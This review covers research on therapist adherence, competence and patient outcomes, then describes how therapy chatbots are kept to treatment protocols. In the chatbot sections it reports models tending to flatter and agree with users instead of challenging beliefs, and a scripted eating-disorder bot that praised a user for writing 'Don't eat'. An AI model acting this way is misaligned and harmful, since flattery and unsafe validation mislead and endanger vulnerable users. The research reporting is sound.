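Bergvall and colleagues studied two psychiatric clinics in Stockholm, where 23 therapists treated 85 patients for depression or anxiety disorders. Trained observers rated adherence from a recording of each patient's fifth session. Patients and therapists also rated adherence for the whole treatment. To measure competence, the researchers had each therapist conduct a 45-minute session with the same fictional patient, who had panic attacks and depression and was played by a psychology student.

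About three-quarters of the therapists passed the competence threshold. Patients improved a lot from before to after treatment (effect sizes of 0.80 to 1.36), though there was no comparison group. Neither competence nor adherence was meaningfully linked to how much patients improved. Two of the effects for adherence were statistically reliable but tiny (*d* = 0.03).

This study is weak evidence of no link. Even if we ignore the grouping of patients under therapists, a study of 85 people would detect a true correlation of 0.17 only about a third of the time. Alliance did not predict outcome in this study either, despite its much better record in other studies, which suggests that the sample was too small. It is also unclear whether skill in a role-play carries over to real patients, since the two earlier studies that checked found only a weak association. The adherence ratings depended heavily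 on who gave them, with patients and therapists agreeing no better than chance about the same treatment.

Dagnan, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, looked at a trial of two treatments for depression in adults with intellectual disabilities. One was behavioural activation, which helps people do more rewarding things, and the other was guided self-help. Raters scored the quality of recorded sessions for 93 of the 161 participants. Quality had no reliable link with depression overall. The link differed between the two treatments, but the difference was only just reliable and its direction is unclear. The paper describes better sessions as going with better results in behavioural activation and worse results in self-help, but its coefficients seem to imply the reverse, since higher scores on its scale mean more depression.

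A larger study, *A secondary exploratory study of associations between patient- and clinician-reported clinical outcomes* (Ruud, Šaltytė Benth and colleagues, 2025), measured fidelity for whole services. It followed 325 patients with psychosis during a Norwegian trial of 39 clinical units. Each unit chose two of four recommended practices, such as educating families or managing medication. The researchers randomly picked one of the two for training and regular visits, and gave the unit only a written manual for the other. Every six months, two assessors visited to interview staff, read documents and score fidelity from 1 to 5.

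Higher fidelity was not associated with more improvement in any of the analyses. In one analysis, of units with support for medication management, patients' symptoms improved less where fidelity was higher. That result came from only six to eight units, and Ruud and colleagues think it may be due to chance.

The random assignment gives a more direct test, because fidelity rose for a known reason. Support greatly increased fidelity to a programme that teaches patients to manage their illness and prevent relapses (*d* = 2.24). In the first six months, patients at the supported units reported more improvement in their relationships than patients at the other units. In the next six months they did worse than the others, which cancelled out the gain.

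The study still can't show much about individual clinicians. Fidelity was scored by unit, and many patients had received little or none of the practice being scored, so a unit could score high even if a particular patient got none of the treatment. The number of patients who filled in the main questionnaire also fell from 309 at the start to 116 at eighteen months.

### Counting techniques in 90,934 transcripts

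The largest positive result comes from typed therapy sessions. *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, 2020) started with 90,934 session transcripts of online CBT in England. All the patients had a qualified therapist and an approved protocol for their disorder. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*, a psychologist first tagged what therapists wrote in nearly 300 sessions, using 24 categories. The researchers trained a model on these examples and had it tag the rest.

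The final analysis covered 14,899 patients. Those whose therapists made more use of CBT change methods, the techniques meant to alter thoughts and behaviour, were more likely to improve by more than measurement error could explain (odds ratio 1.11, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.17). If half of the patients would otherwise have improved, that ratio would raise the figure to about 53 per cent. More talk unrelated to therapy was associated with lower odds of improvement (odds ratio 0.89).

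This result differs from the meta-analyses mainly in statistical significance. With nearly 15,000 patients, researchers have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.02. The adherence studies that Power and colleagues pooled averaged about 54 patients, and their combined interval easily includes a small positive effect. Both results are consistent with a small benefit from using more of the prescribed techniques.

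Ewbank and colleagues also measured something other than adherence. Their model counted how much CBT technique the therapist used, without checking whether the manual prescribed that technique for that patient at that point. A therapist who spent a long time on the wrong exercise could still have had a high count. The finding is therefore better evidence for spending sessions on therapy than for following a manual. It also does not show that the techniques caused the improvement, because a patient who is coping well may leave the therapist more time to use them. All the researchers worked for Ieso Digital Health, a company that provides online therapy.

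### Other machine-rated studies

Automatic scoring lets researchers code every session instead of a small sample, so other groups have used it on a large scale. *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* covered 166,644 clients, 4,973 therapists and more than 20 million messages. A model coded the therapists' interventions and the topics discussed. Predictions based on all of these codes together had a correlation of 0.46 with clients' satisfaction and 0.43 with their engagement, but below 0.2 with the change in their depression scores. The content of a conversation seems to be much more closely related to whether clients like the service and keep using it than to whether they become less depressed.

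*Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome* analysed 2,974 sessions at a university counselling centre. Clients improved more with therapists who asked more open questions and more often reflected back what clients had told them. But among clients of the same therapist, those with whom the therapist used these skills more did not improve more. The competence correlation similarly drops when researchers account for which patients share a therapist. Perhaps good therapists happen to talk this way, and the talk itself does little. The software's empathy ratings had no reliable link with improvement.

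These were general counselling skills, not adherence to a manual. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) also measured general skills in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*. They used a language model to score 1,573 sessions with 37 clients, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters (0.60 to 0.81). When therapists showed more empathy or explored a subject further, clients tended to disclose slightly more in their next turn and to express more sadness and anxiety. The researchers did not link the scores to changes in symptoms, so it is unclear whether this was good for the clients. They also did not try to score techniques specific to a type of therapy, because the transcripts lacked reliable information about which type each therapist used.

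### The least competent therapists

A correlation measures how well results fit a straight line, where each extra point of skill makes about the same difference. It could miss a pattern in which most therapists are good enough and only the weakest do harm.

According to Dagnan and colleagues, a 2015 CBT study by Branson, Shafran and Myles found no linear relation between competence and outcome, but the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst. Bergvall and colleagues add that patients of the most competent therapists were more likely to improve and less likely to deteriorate, and that the reverse was true for the least competent. They suggest that differences in skill may hardly matter across a wide middle range.

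This is probably the most useful finding in this literature for preventing harm. It suggests that a minimum standard could protect patients even if pushing every therapist towards a perfect score would achieve little. But the evidence is limited, because a tenth of a group of therapists is usually a handful of people, and one or two with unlucky caseloads could produce the pattern. The finding also concerns competence, so it does not show that a minimum level of adherence would have the same effect.

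The Stockholm study could not answer this question. Seven of its 29 therapists fell below the competence threshold, but even they scored as advanced beginners, so the study included no very incompetent therapists. Only four of the 85 patients had clearly worse symptoms on any measure after treatment, too few to tell whether patients of less competent therapists were more likely to get worse.

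## Why is the link between adherence and outcome so weak?

The simplest explanation for the pooled correlation of 0.06 is that the techniques matter little, and some evidence supports this. Therapies with very different techniques often get similar results, and therapists use their own school's techniques less than one might expect. For *The role of therapists' treatment adherence, professional experience, therapeutic alliance*, Tschuschke, Crameri and colleagues (2014) rated 262 recorded sessions from 81 therapies in ordinary Swiss practices. The therapists belonged to eight schools, from psychoanalysis to Gestalt therapy. Depending on the school, only 4.2 to 27.8 per cent of their interventions were specific to their own school. At least half were common to most therapies, and the rest came from other schools.

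But the explanation can't be complete, because some techniques do matter. *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* (Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko, 1998) notes that exposure has consistently worked better for phobias than other behavioural procedures. If adherence studies can miss a benefit like that, something about therapy, or about the studies, must be hiding it.

### Narrow range and noisy scores

A correlation tends to be weaker when the people studied differ less. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less within a professional team, where everyone is tall. Similarly, trials train and supervise their therapists until most of them follow the manual fairly closely. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of CBT for anxious young people, the therapists' average adherence scores ranged from 3.83 to 5.43, all above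 the 3.0 that the researchers had set as the minimum for adequate adherence.

Suppose the correlation between adherence and outcome is 0.30 among therapists in general, and training halves the spread of adherence. If *r* is the full correlation and *u* is the fraction of the spread that remains, the correlation in the trial is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.30 and *u* = 0.5, this is 0.15 divided by 0.966, or about 0.155. Training has cut the correlation almost in half without changing how much adherence helps.

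Measurement error weakens the observed link further. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. The correlation researchers should expect to see is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If adherence scores have a reliability of 0.6 and outcome scores 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.30 × √0.48, or about 0.21.

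The two problems also make each other worse. Training shrinks the real differences between therapists but doesn't reduce the raters' errors, so errors make up more of the remaining variation. Halving the real spread would lower the reliability of the adherence scores from 0.6 to about 0.27, and the correlation of 0.30 would then appear as roughly 0.07, almost exactly what Power and colleagues found for adherence.

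This is probably too generous to adherence. In one trial of cognitive therapy, described below, pairs of raters reached reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.60 on two adherence scales, even though the therapists had all had the same training. But those figures describe how well raters agree about one session, which may be a poor guide to a whole treatment. Bergvall and colleagues similarly argue that raters need several sessions to score competence reliably, because the patient and the events of the day affect how well a therapist does.

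The studies of routine care described earlier found no stronger link than trials did, which is some evidence that a narrow range of adherence isn't the main reason for the weak link. Tschuschke and colleagues found no statistically reliable link in ordinary practice either, but their study is only a modest test because, with 81 patients, researchers would detect an observed correlation of 0.21 about half the time. Much of the variation in adherence was also between schools of therapy, so the study partly compared psychoanalysts with Gestalt therapists rather than comparing therapists who followed the same method more or less closely.

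### Patients who would do well or badly anyway

*Understanding Processes of Change* (DeRubeis, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014) uses simulated data to show another way a real effect can look small. Some patients recover with almost any therapist, and some do not improve even with an excellent one. Only the patients in between can show whether good therapy makes a difference, but researchers usually analyse all patients together.

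Suppose a third of patients are in the middle group, where the quality of therapy has a correlation of 0.5 with outcome, and the correlation is zero in the other groups. If outcomes are equally spread in every group, the correlation across all patients is about 0.17. It drops to about 0.13 if the patients who recover anyway finish one standard deviation above the middle group on average, and those who never improve finish one below.

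The 0.17 that Power and colleagues found for competence could mean that skill matters slightly for everyone or a great deal for a minority, and we can't tell which from an average alone. But averaging should dilute the effect of alliance too. Dilution or measurement error can explain why adherence predicts outcome so much less well than alliance only if it affects adherence more.

### Giving more to the patients who need more

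Stiles and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to adherence in particular. Therapists watch how the patient is doing and use more of a technique when the patient seems to need it. If they do this well, the technique can be essential and still have no correlation with outcome.

Suppose a patient's outcome equals 10, minus their need, plus the dose of a technique they receive. Each extra unit of the technique then improves every patient's outcome by one point.

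| Patient | Need | Dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Hard, with a full dose | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Hard, with slightly too little | 6 | 5 | 9 |

When the therapist gives each patient a full dose, the hard patient gets three times as much of the technique as the easy one and ends up with the same score. A researcher who knew only the doses and outcomes would conclude that the technique does nothing, although the hard patient would have scored 4 without it. If the hard patient gets 5 units instead of 6, he still receives more than the easy patient but has a worse outcome, so the correlation is negative and the technique seems harmful.

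*The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) gives a clinical example. A psychodynamic therapist may have to repeat and rephrase an interpretation for a patient with little insight, and such patients are likely to do worse than insightful ones anyway. Patients who hear more interpretations will then have poorer outcomes, even if interpretations help.

This also explains why competence and alliance have predicted outcome better than adherence. Raters who score competence already allow for what the patient needed, while most adherence scales record only how much the therapist did. Stiles and colleagues add that using more of a technique can help when patients are getting too little of it, but the correlation then reflects the size of the shortage rather than the importance of the technique.

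There is some evidence that therapists adjust in this way even when they work from manuals. In a study of two manualised treatments for depression, described by Stiles and colleagues, therapists tended to use more emotional and relationship-focused techniques with patients who became overinvolved with other people. In the cognitive-behavioural treatment, they used more cognitive and behavioural techniques with patients who kept their distance. Both kinds of patient did about equally well. People also compensate when researchers try to control what they do. In an experiment on diagnostic interviews, interviewers used four contrasting styles with mothers of children referred for help, and obtained very similar amounts of information and feeling in different ways.

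The argument has two weaknesses. One is that it predicts a correlation near zero only if therapists match the dose to the need very closely or tend to give the hardest patients too little. Suppose two easy patients need 2 units each and two hard patients need 6, and the therapist gives one of each pair a unit too much and the other a unit too little. The doses are 1, 3, 5 and 7, the outcomes are 9, 11, 9 and 11, and the correlation is 0.45. Random mistakes like these leave the technique's benefit visible in the correlation. Giving the hardest patients too little seems more likely than close matching, since a therapist has limited time.

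The other weakness is that responsiveness can explain any result. Stiles and colleagues themselves say that it may produce positive, negative or zero correlations. To test it, researchers have to measure what patients need before the therapist responds, and they rarely do this well. Kramer and Stiles examined 178 works that cited the 1998 paper and found that 120 acknowledged the problem without proposing a way to deal with it.

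### Does adherence come before improvement?

A patient's improvement may make it easier for the therapist to follow the manual, as may have happened in the online CBT transcripts. This would strengthen the correlation between adherence and outcome, so it can't explain why the correlation is weak. The true benefit of adherence would then be even smaller than the correlation suggests.

Researchers can separate cause from effect by measuring adherence in one session and looking separately at the change in symptoms before and after it. Feeley, DeRubeis and Gelfand (1999), in *The Temporal Relation of Adherence and Alliance to Symptom Change*, did this with 25 patients who received cognitive therapy for depression, about half of whom also took an antidepressant. Raters listened to the second session and two later ones. They scored "concrete" techniques, which are specific and problem-focused,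 separately from "abstract" discussion of the therapy and the patient's general beliefs.

Patients whose therapists used more of the concrete techniques in session two improved more afterwards (*r* = 0.39). The abstract scale, the alliance and the therapist's warmth and empathy did not predict later improvement. Earlier improvement did not predict later use of concrete techniques, so there was no sign that a patient's improvement made it easier for the therapist to adhere. An earlier study by two of the same researchers also found that concrete techniques predicted later change.

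But with 25 patients, a correlation of 0.39 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.01 to 0.68. Feeley and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass, because they had predicted the direction. They also point out that timing doesn't rule out a third factor, as some patients may be both easier to treat in a structured way and more likely to recover.

A later study did not find the same thing. In *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, Don and colleagues (2021) found that adherence in the first five weeks of CBT for depression barely correlated with later change in symptoms (−0.05). Earlier change did not predict later adherence either (0.11 and 0.04 at two points). The editorial *Contemporary Issues in Defining the Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* notes that therapists in this study rated their own adherence on an item, a much cruder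 measure than having trained raters listen to recordings.

Reverse causation therefore has little support so far. The contrast between the two scales in the 1999 study may be more useful. Most depressed patients can use similar amounts of agenda-setting and homework, so therapists may vary these less according to need, which would make their benefit easier to see. This explanation is speculative, but it would fit the responsiveness argument.

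### Can a therapist adhere too closely?

The correlation would also be near zero if moderate adherence were best. For example, five therapists might have adherence scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their patients might improve by 2, 5, 6, 5 and 2 points. Adherence makes a large difference here, but the correlation is exactly zero because the rise and the fall cancel out.

Barber and colleagues reported a curved relation of this kind in a 2006 study of counselling for drug users, which is the usual source for the idea that therapists should aim for moderate adherence. *Challenging rigidity in Anorexia (treatment, training and supervision)*, a paper that questions close adherence to manuals, reports that outcomes in that study depended less on adherence when the alliance was strong. It also cites a study of panic disorder in which adherence was unhelpful for patients who were not ready to change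 and made no difference for more motivated ones.

These findings suggest that the best level of adherence varies from patient to patient. But a curve is a poor explanation for the near-zero average across studies. The rise and fall cancel only if therapists are spread evenly on both sides of the best level. Most therapists in trials adhere fairly closely, so most should be above that level. If only the therapists with scores of 3, 4 and 5 had taken part in the imaginary study, the correlation would be strongly negative. But the pooled correlation is slightly positive. Either most trial therapists are still below the level at which more adherence does harm, or that level exists only for some patients.

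The evidence that the effect of adherence depends on alliance is also mixed. Don and colleagues found that adherence and alliance did not interact in predicting later improvement.

### Pressing the technique on a reluctant patient

*Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues, 1996) provides the best-known evidence that close adherence can do harm. The study included 30 patients, half of whom also took an antidepressant, and four therapists. The therapists each had at least eight years of practice but had learned cognitive therapy for the project. The researchers randomly chose one session per patient, from the fourth to the seventh, and coded three ten-minute segments of it.

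Coders counted how often the therapist pointed out how one part of a patient's life affected another, especially how distorted thoughts affected mood, a link central to cognitive therapy. One example was "When you think of yourself as a failure, you become depressed." Other coders rated the alliance and how deeply the patient engaged with their own feelings.

At the end of treatment, a stronger focus on these links was associated with worse depression on one of three measures, an interviewer-scored scale (*r* = 0.44). The correlations with patients' own depression scores and with their general functioning were in the same direction but not statistically significant. Halfway through treatment, the focus was not associated with any of the three measures. A better alliance, by contrast, was associated with better results on all three at the end.

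To understand the unexpected result, Castonguay and colleagues read the transcripts of the 15 sessions with the most focus on these links. The alliance was below average in nine of them. One patient had seen her husband driving with another woman and wanted to talk about how much it hurt. Her therapist kept trying to sort the experience into situation, thoughts and emotions, and returning to her thoughts as the cause of her sadness and rage. The patient insisted that her feelings were justified. Each time she tried to return to what had happened, the therapist explained the model again.

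Eight of the nine sessions followed this pattern, in which the patient resisted and the therapist tried again to persuade them. In two of those eight, the therapist attributed the patient's hostility or difficulty talking about certain subjects to distorted thinking. In the ninth, the therapist used a different technique but applied similar pressure, urging a reluctant patient to apply for jobs.

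In the other six sessions, therapists used the same technique just as heavily and the patients worked with it. They might disagree about whether a particular thought was true, but they accepted that it was worth examining. In five of the six, the therapist also discussed what the patient could do, for example about a marital conflict, and how doing it might make them feel. Only one of the nine strained sessions included much of this.

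The statistical evidence is weaker than these vivid transcripts may suggest. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.44 runs from about 0.08 to 0.70. The researchers tested the focus on these links against six outcomes, three halfway through and three at the end, and only one test was statistically reliable. If the tests were independent, that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The correlation was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for alliance. They also tested directly whether the technique did more harm when the alliance was poor, and found no reliable interaction.

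The timing is also odd, because nearly 90 per cent of the improvement had happened by the middle of treatment, when the technique had no link with outcome. The analysis did not separate change before the coded session from change after it, so it cannot rule out the responsiveness argument's prediction that therapists pressed harder with patients who were already doing badly.

It is also unclear whether the therapists were rigid or the manual's advice was bad. Therapists who responded to apathy or opposition by challenging the patient's distorted views of the therapy were following the manual. A more skilful therapist might have chosen a better moment, but the instruction itself may have been wrong for a patient with a real grievance.

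### Later tests of the same idea

The 1999 timing study drew on the same group of patients and the same four therapists, but found that greater use of concrete techniques in session two was associated with better results. The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured different techniques in different sessions and defined outcome differently. Still, the same few patients have provided evidence both for and against close adherence, and how a study measures adherence seems to matter as much as what the therapists did. A smaller study before the 1996 one found that links of this kind tended to go with improvement.

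A follow-up, *Integrative Cognitive Therapy for Depression* (Castonguay, Schut and colleagues, 2004), changed the manual instead. It trained seven graduate students to stop when they saw signs of strain, invite the patient to talk about it, and look for some truth in the patient's complaint before going back to the technique. The 11 patients who completed this treatment and entered the analysis improved more than the 10 patients on a waiting list. But the therapy may well have worked for the same reasons as ordinary cognitive therapy. No group received the ordinary version, so the trial could not show that repairing the alliance helped. The analysis also excluded a twelfth patient because the therapist had not followed the new protocol.

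Not all CBT therapists respond to strain by pressing on. In another small study, *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair*, Muran and colleagues (2022) found that therapists tried various ways to get the collaboration working again. It is still hard to say how often the pattern from 1996 occurs and how much harm it does.

### What training in a manual did to therapists

The Vanderbilt II project is stronger evidence in one respect, because the researchers set out to raise adherence and then looked at what else changed. Sixteen experienced psychologists and psychiatrists treated patients in their usual way, spent about a year learning a manual for short-term psychodynamic therapy, and then treated new patients with it. *Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Henry, Strupp and colleagues, 1993) reports that after training the therapists asked more open-ended questions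 and paid more attention to emotions in the session and to their relationship with the patient. But they also had more negative exchanges with patients, including more remarks that carried mixed messages.

In a companion paper, Henry, Schacht and colleagues (1993) found that the therapists' average adherence to the manual rose from 113 to 153 on the project's scale. Nearly all of the gain came from the groups taught by one of the two trainers, where adherence rose from 113 to 181. In the other trainer's groups, it rose only from 113 to 125. The two trainers had written the manual together and used the same curriculum.

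Adherence also depended on the therapist's personality. The therapists completed a questionnaire about how they treated themselves at their worst. The four who were most critical and controlling of themselves adhered most closely to the manual after training. The increase in mixed messages came only from therapists hostile or neglectful towards themselves. Among the seven who were kinder to themselves, mixed messages became slightly less common.

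This suggests another reason for the weak correlation. If the therapists who follow a manual most closely also tend to be harsher with patients, the harm from their harshness could hide the benefit of following the manual. However, a few people's scores are weak evidence for such a general claim. The study also had no comparison group of therapists who went without the training, so something else may have caused the changes, and raters scored only the third session of each therapy.

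Worse exchanges did not clearly lead to worse outcomes. *The Effects of Training in Time-Limited Dynamic Psychotherapy* (Bein, Anderson and colleagues, 2000) compared patients treated before and after the training. Results at the end of treatment supported neither of its two hypotheses, and results a year later were mixed. Vanderbilt II is therefore good evidence that training can raise adherence while making conversations worse, but not that it leaves patients worse off.

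### Changing the amount from session to session

An average adherence score doesn't show how much a therapist's approach varies during a treatment. Two therapists can have the same average even if one uses the prescribed techniques about equally in every session and the other uses them heavily in some sessions and hardly at all in others.

Owen and Hilsenroth (2014), in *Treatment Adherence*, examined this in 70 patients who received psychodynamic therapy from 28 trainees. Raters scored how much psychodynamic technique the therapist used in the third session, the ninth and one near the end. The researchers then calculated how far the scores for each patient's therapy were from a straight line fitted to them.

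Patients whose scores varied more tended to improve more. Variation accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences in outcome, on both a symptom checklist and patients' own ratings of their improvement. The link remained after controlling for the average level of technique, the alliance and differences between therapists. The average level was not a statistically reliable predictor, although its correlations with outcome (0.21 and 0.17) were larger than the pooled figure for adherence.

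Owen and Hilsenroth think the variation reflects therapists adjusting to what their patients needed. That is plausible, but they did not measure whether the changes were appropriate, so a flexible therapist and an inconsistent one could get the same score. They also used only three sessions. A straight line through three points leaves little room for variation, so the measure mostly shows how far the ninth session was from a line through the other two. And because the study included only patients who had stayed for at least nine sessions, it can't show whether changes of approach led others to leave earlier. The researchers call for a replication.

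### What can we conclude from a correlation near zero?

Responsiveness and poor measurement seem to be the main reasons the link is so weak, and both would hide any real benefit of adherence. Damage from rigid adherence probably explains some of the variation between patients, but there is too little evidence to say it explains the weak average link. Many of the techniques on adherence scales may also do little, and correlational studies are poor at ruling that out.

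Most of the studies compared therapists who followed the manual closely with therapists who followed it slightly less closely, so they provide little evidence that therapists can ignore it. A technique can also help a patient even when the correlation is weak, as it did for the patient who would have scored 4 without it.

The weak link gives us reason to doubt that raising trained therapists' adherence scores would, by itself, help their patients much on average. It also means a high score is poor evidence that a particular patient is being treated well. For example, the therapist who kept explaining the model to the woman who had seen her husband with someone else was following the manual closely.

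Varying adherence independently of what patients need would give better evidence. This is difficult with therapists because they compensate when a patient is struggling, but should be easier with software. A developer could randomly assign users to versions of an assistant that follow the same protocol more or less strictly. A scripted assistant can't give a struggling user more help unless its designers planned for that. If stricter versions made no difference in a large trial of this kind, it would be much harder to argue that good judgement was hiding the benefit of adherence.

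## How are assistants held to a protocol, and do they keep to it?

How strictly an assistant follows a protocol depends largely on how much its designers leave to the language model. In the strictest systems, ordinary software picks every reply and no language model writes anything. In the loosest, developers train a model to behave in a certain way and rely on it to keep doing so. Most recent assistants are somewhere in between, and some combine several methods.

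### Replies written in advance

A scripted assistant can send only prewritten replies, so it keeps to its protocol almost perfectly, and experts can read every reply before anyone uses the system. Its weakness is that a conversation can take too many paths to script separately. If an assistant offers three choices at each of ten steps and the paths never rejoin, someone has to write 59,049 endings. Designers avoid this by merging paths, but then a single reply has to suit everyone who reaches that point, which is how Tessa came to praise a user for writing "Don't eat".

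Scripted messages can also make a chatbot rigid and repetitive, as Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*. They based their chatbot on a scripted one, Cady. Clinicians helped turn Cady's script into instructions for a language model, and the team then had to find out whether the model would follow them.

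### A program that moves the model through stages

In a somewhat looser arrangement, a language model writes the replies, but an ordinary program decides which part of the protocol it works on. The breakup chatbot *overit* works this way. Menzel and colleagues describe what happens at each turn:

1. The program assembles a set of instructions. It contains general guidance, the user's answers to a distress questionnaire, the date of the breakup, the former partner's first name, and the instructions for the current phase only.
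2. One call to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the reply from these instructions and the conversation so far.
3. A second call reads the last three exchanges and gives a yes-or-no verdict on five milestones: whether the user has voiced a core belief that limits them, whether that belief has met a challenge, whether the user has genuinely considered another interpretation, whether they have expressed a new insight, and whether the conversation has reached a natural close.
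4. The program uses the number of turns and the verdicts to decide which phase's instructions to send next.

For example, a user in the second phase might write, "She left because nobody could put up with me." Under that phase's instructions, the model must identify at least one such belief and begin exploring the evidence for and against it, so it might ask what makes the user think so. The second call marks the first milestone as reached. The program can then move on to the third phase, in which the model must help the user imagine at least one alternative.

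Menzel and colleagues did not put the whole protocol into one set of instructions, for two reasons. First, models follow instructions less well as their number grows, especially when the relevant ones are in the middle of a long text. Second, models tend to agree with people, as a side effect of the training that makes them seem empathic. If the same instructions ask a model to validate a user's feelings and to challenge the user's beliefs, it tends to validate, which is a serious fault in a treatment that works by changing beliefs.

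The program has only limited control over the conversation. It changes phases mainly by counting turns, in a session of at most 18. It enforces only the first milestone, by keeping the conversation from going past the second phase until the user has voiced a limiting belief. A user could therefore reach the closing phase without considering another interpretation, even if the second call had noticed this. Splitting the work also doesn't fully solve the problem of agreement, since the call that writes the reply still has to be warm while questioning the belief.

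It is hard to say how well *overit* keeps to its protocol, because Menzel and colleagues measured users' distress, insights and opinion of the app, not whether the conversations did what each phase required.

### What stricter control can cost

The idea behind *overit* comes from *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024). In this design, an expert writes a script in ordinary language that divides the conversation into sections, lists the tasks in each one and states which section may follow which. The model can spend several turns on a section, reorder the tasks, or answer a question before returning to them. Because it must always be in one specific section, a clinician can later trace how the conversation went.

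Wasenmüller and colleagues tested two versions of an assistant on an eight-section script adapted from a psychologist-designed chatbot. In one version, a single model call determined whether the section was finished, chose the next one and wrote the reply. The other version used a separate call for each of these tasks. Each version held 50 conversations with simulated patients, which produced about 290 changes of section.

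The version with separate calls followed the script's rules about what came next more often than the other version (94.2 per cent of changes against 86.8 per cent). But its first reply after a change made sense in context less often (87.6 per cent against 96.9 per cent). The new instructions came from outside the conversation and seemed to make the model respond less to what the patient had just said. For example, it sometimes asked patients how they were doing when they had already answered.

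In more than 80 per cent of the rule-breaking changes, the assistant went straight from offering exercises to ending the conversation. Almost always, the simulated patient had said that none of the exercises appealed to them or that they wanted to stop. So the stricter version seems to have scored higher partly because it carried on with such patients, much as the therapists in the 1996 depression study kept pressing their technique on reluctant patients. Wasenmüller and colleagues leave open which behaviour would be better for treatment.

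The study used a small and now old model, GPT-4o mini, and involved no real patients. A larger model judged whether replies were coherent and whether the assistant had finished a section before leaving it. It rated fewer than half of the sections as properly complete in either version, but the researchers read those conversations and found no clear failures. Wasenmüller runs a company that makes a mental health chatbot, and the other two researchers advise it.

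### Approved actions as tools

A tool is a named action that a program makes available to a model, such as searching a database or sending an email. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) used tools to influence how a model conducts therapy. With licensed psychologists, they defined ten therapeutic moves, including asking a question, reflecting back what the client said, challenging a belief and teaching a skill. They made each move a tool and required the model to call at least one before every reply.

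They gave three models transcripts of real sessions of CBT and related therapies, cut off just before the therapist spoke, and had the models write the next turn. Another model then labelled the moves in each reply. Its labels agreed with those of five psychologists about as well as the psychologists agreed with one another (0.64 against 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). For each model, the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between how often the model and the human therapists used each move.

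| Model | No list of moves | List in the instructions | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

Offering the moves as tools nearly halved the average gap, while putting the same descriptions in the instructions barely changed it. Having to name a move before writing seems to affect a model more than reading about the moves does. With the tools, the gap fell by about three-quarters for GPT-5.6 Terra but by only a fifth for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

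Most of the improvement came from the models asking fewer questions. They asked a question in 64 per cent of their turns without the tools and 44 per cent with them, compared with 27 per cent for therapists. Other gaps hardly closed. The models explained how something works, such as why avoidance keeps fear going, in about 1 per cent of turns with or without the tools, compared with 5 per cent for therapists. When the models led whole sessions with simulated clients, they taught a skill almost never without the tools and in only 2 per cent of turns with them.

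The models may have asked so many questions partly because their instructions limited them to two sentences and one action per turn, and allowed a single question to be enough. The same instructions applied with and without the tools, so they don't explain why the tools helped. More fundamentally, a model can talk like a therapist without helping anyone. Baldo and colleagues, who all work for the health company Sword Health, say that a closer match to how therapists talk does not certify competence or safety.

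These tools were also a weak constraint, because the model could choose any of the ten moves at any time. A stricter design would offer only the moves approved for the current stage. Tools constrain a model most when it can't act without them. For example, a customer service assistant with no refund tool can't issue a refund, although it can still promise one.

### The whole protocol in the instructions

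The simplest method is to write the protocol into the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. Kuhlmeier and colleagues did this for behavioural activation, a treatment that helps depressed people do more rewarding things. Their instructions to GPT-4o described seven phases, each with a goal, criteria for finishing it, and examples of good and bad conversations. They repeated the formatting rules at the beginning and end to keep the model from drifting. In early tests, giving the chatbot more freedom made it follow the protocol less closely, so the team fixed the order of the phases.

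A second copy of GPT-4o then played 48 young people with depression. Ten clinicians, eight of them still in training, rated the sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The scale has 14 items scored from 0 to 6, and 3 is satisfactory. The chatbot averaged 4.03 and was satisfactory on 13 items. It did best on steps with a clear procedure, such as assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It did worst at explaining how rewards reinforce an activity (2.92) and at encouraging people to notice how activities affect their mood (3.02).

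The clinicians mainly criticised the chatbot's judgement. For instance, it accepted an evening nap as a planned activity without checking whether a nap was a good idea for that person. At that point the chatbot showed good adherence, since the protocol called for an activity and it obtained one, but poor competence.

Kuhlmeier and colleagues report that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session, but they checked this by looking for markers that the chatbot itself printed. Counting completed phases would not have revealed the problem in two sessions that the clinicians rated poorly throughout. In one, the artificial user kept asking for general self-help advice, and in the other, the user kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered them without returning to the treatment.

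These results probably overstate the chatbot's performance. The artificial users were very compliant, and the clinicians rated them as easy to work with (1.23 out of 6 for difficulty). Some were described as having suicidal thoughts, but none mentioned them in conversation, so the sessions never tested the chatbot's crisis instructions. Only one clinician rated each session in the main analysis, and agreement was moderate when another therapist rated 18 of the sessions again. The study also didn't test a version of the chatbot without the protocol, so we can't tell how much the instructions contributed.

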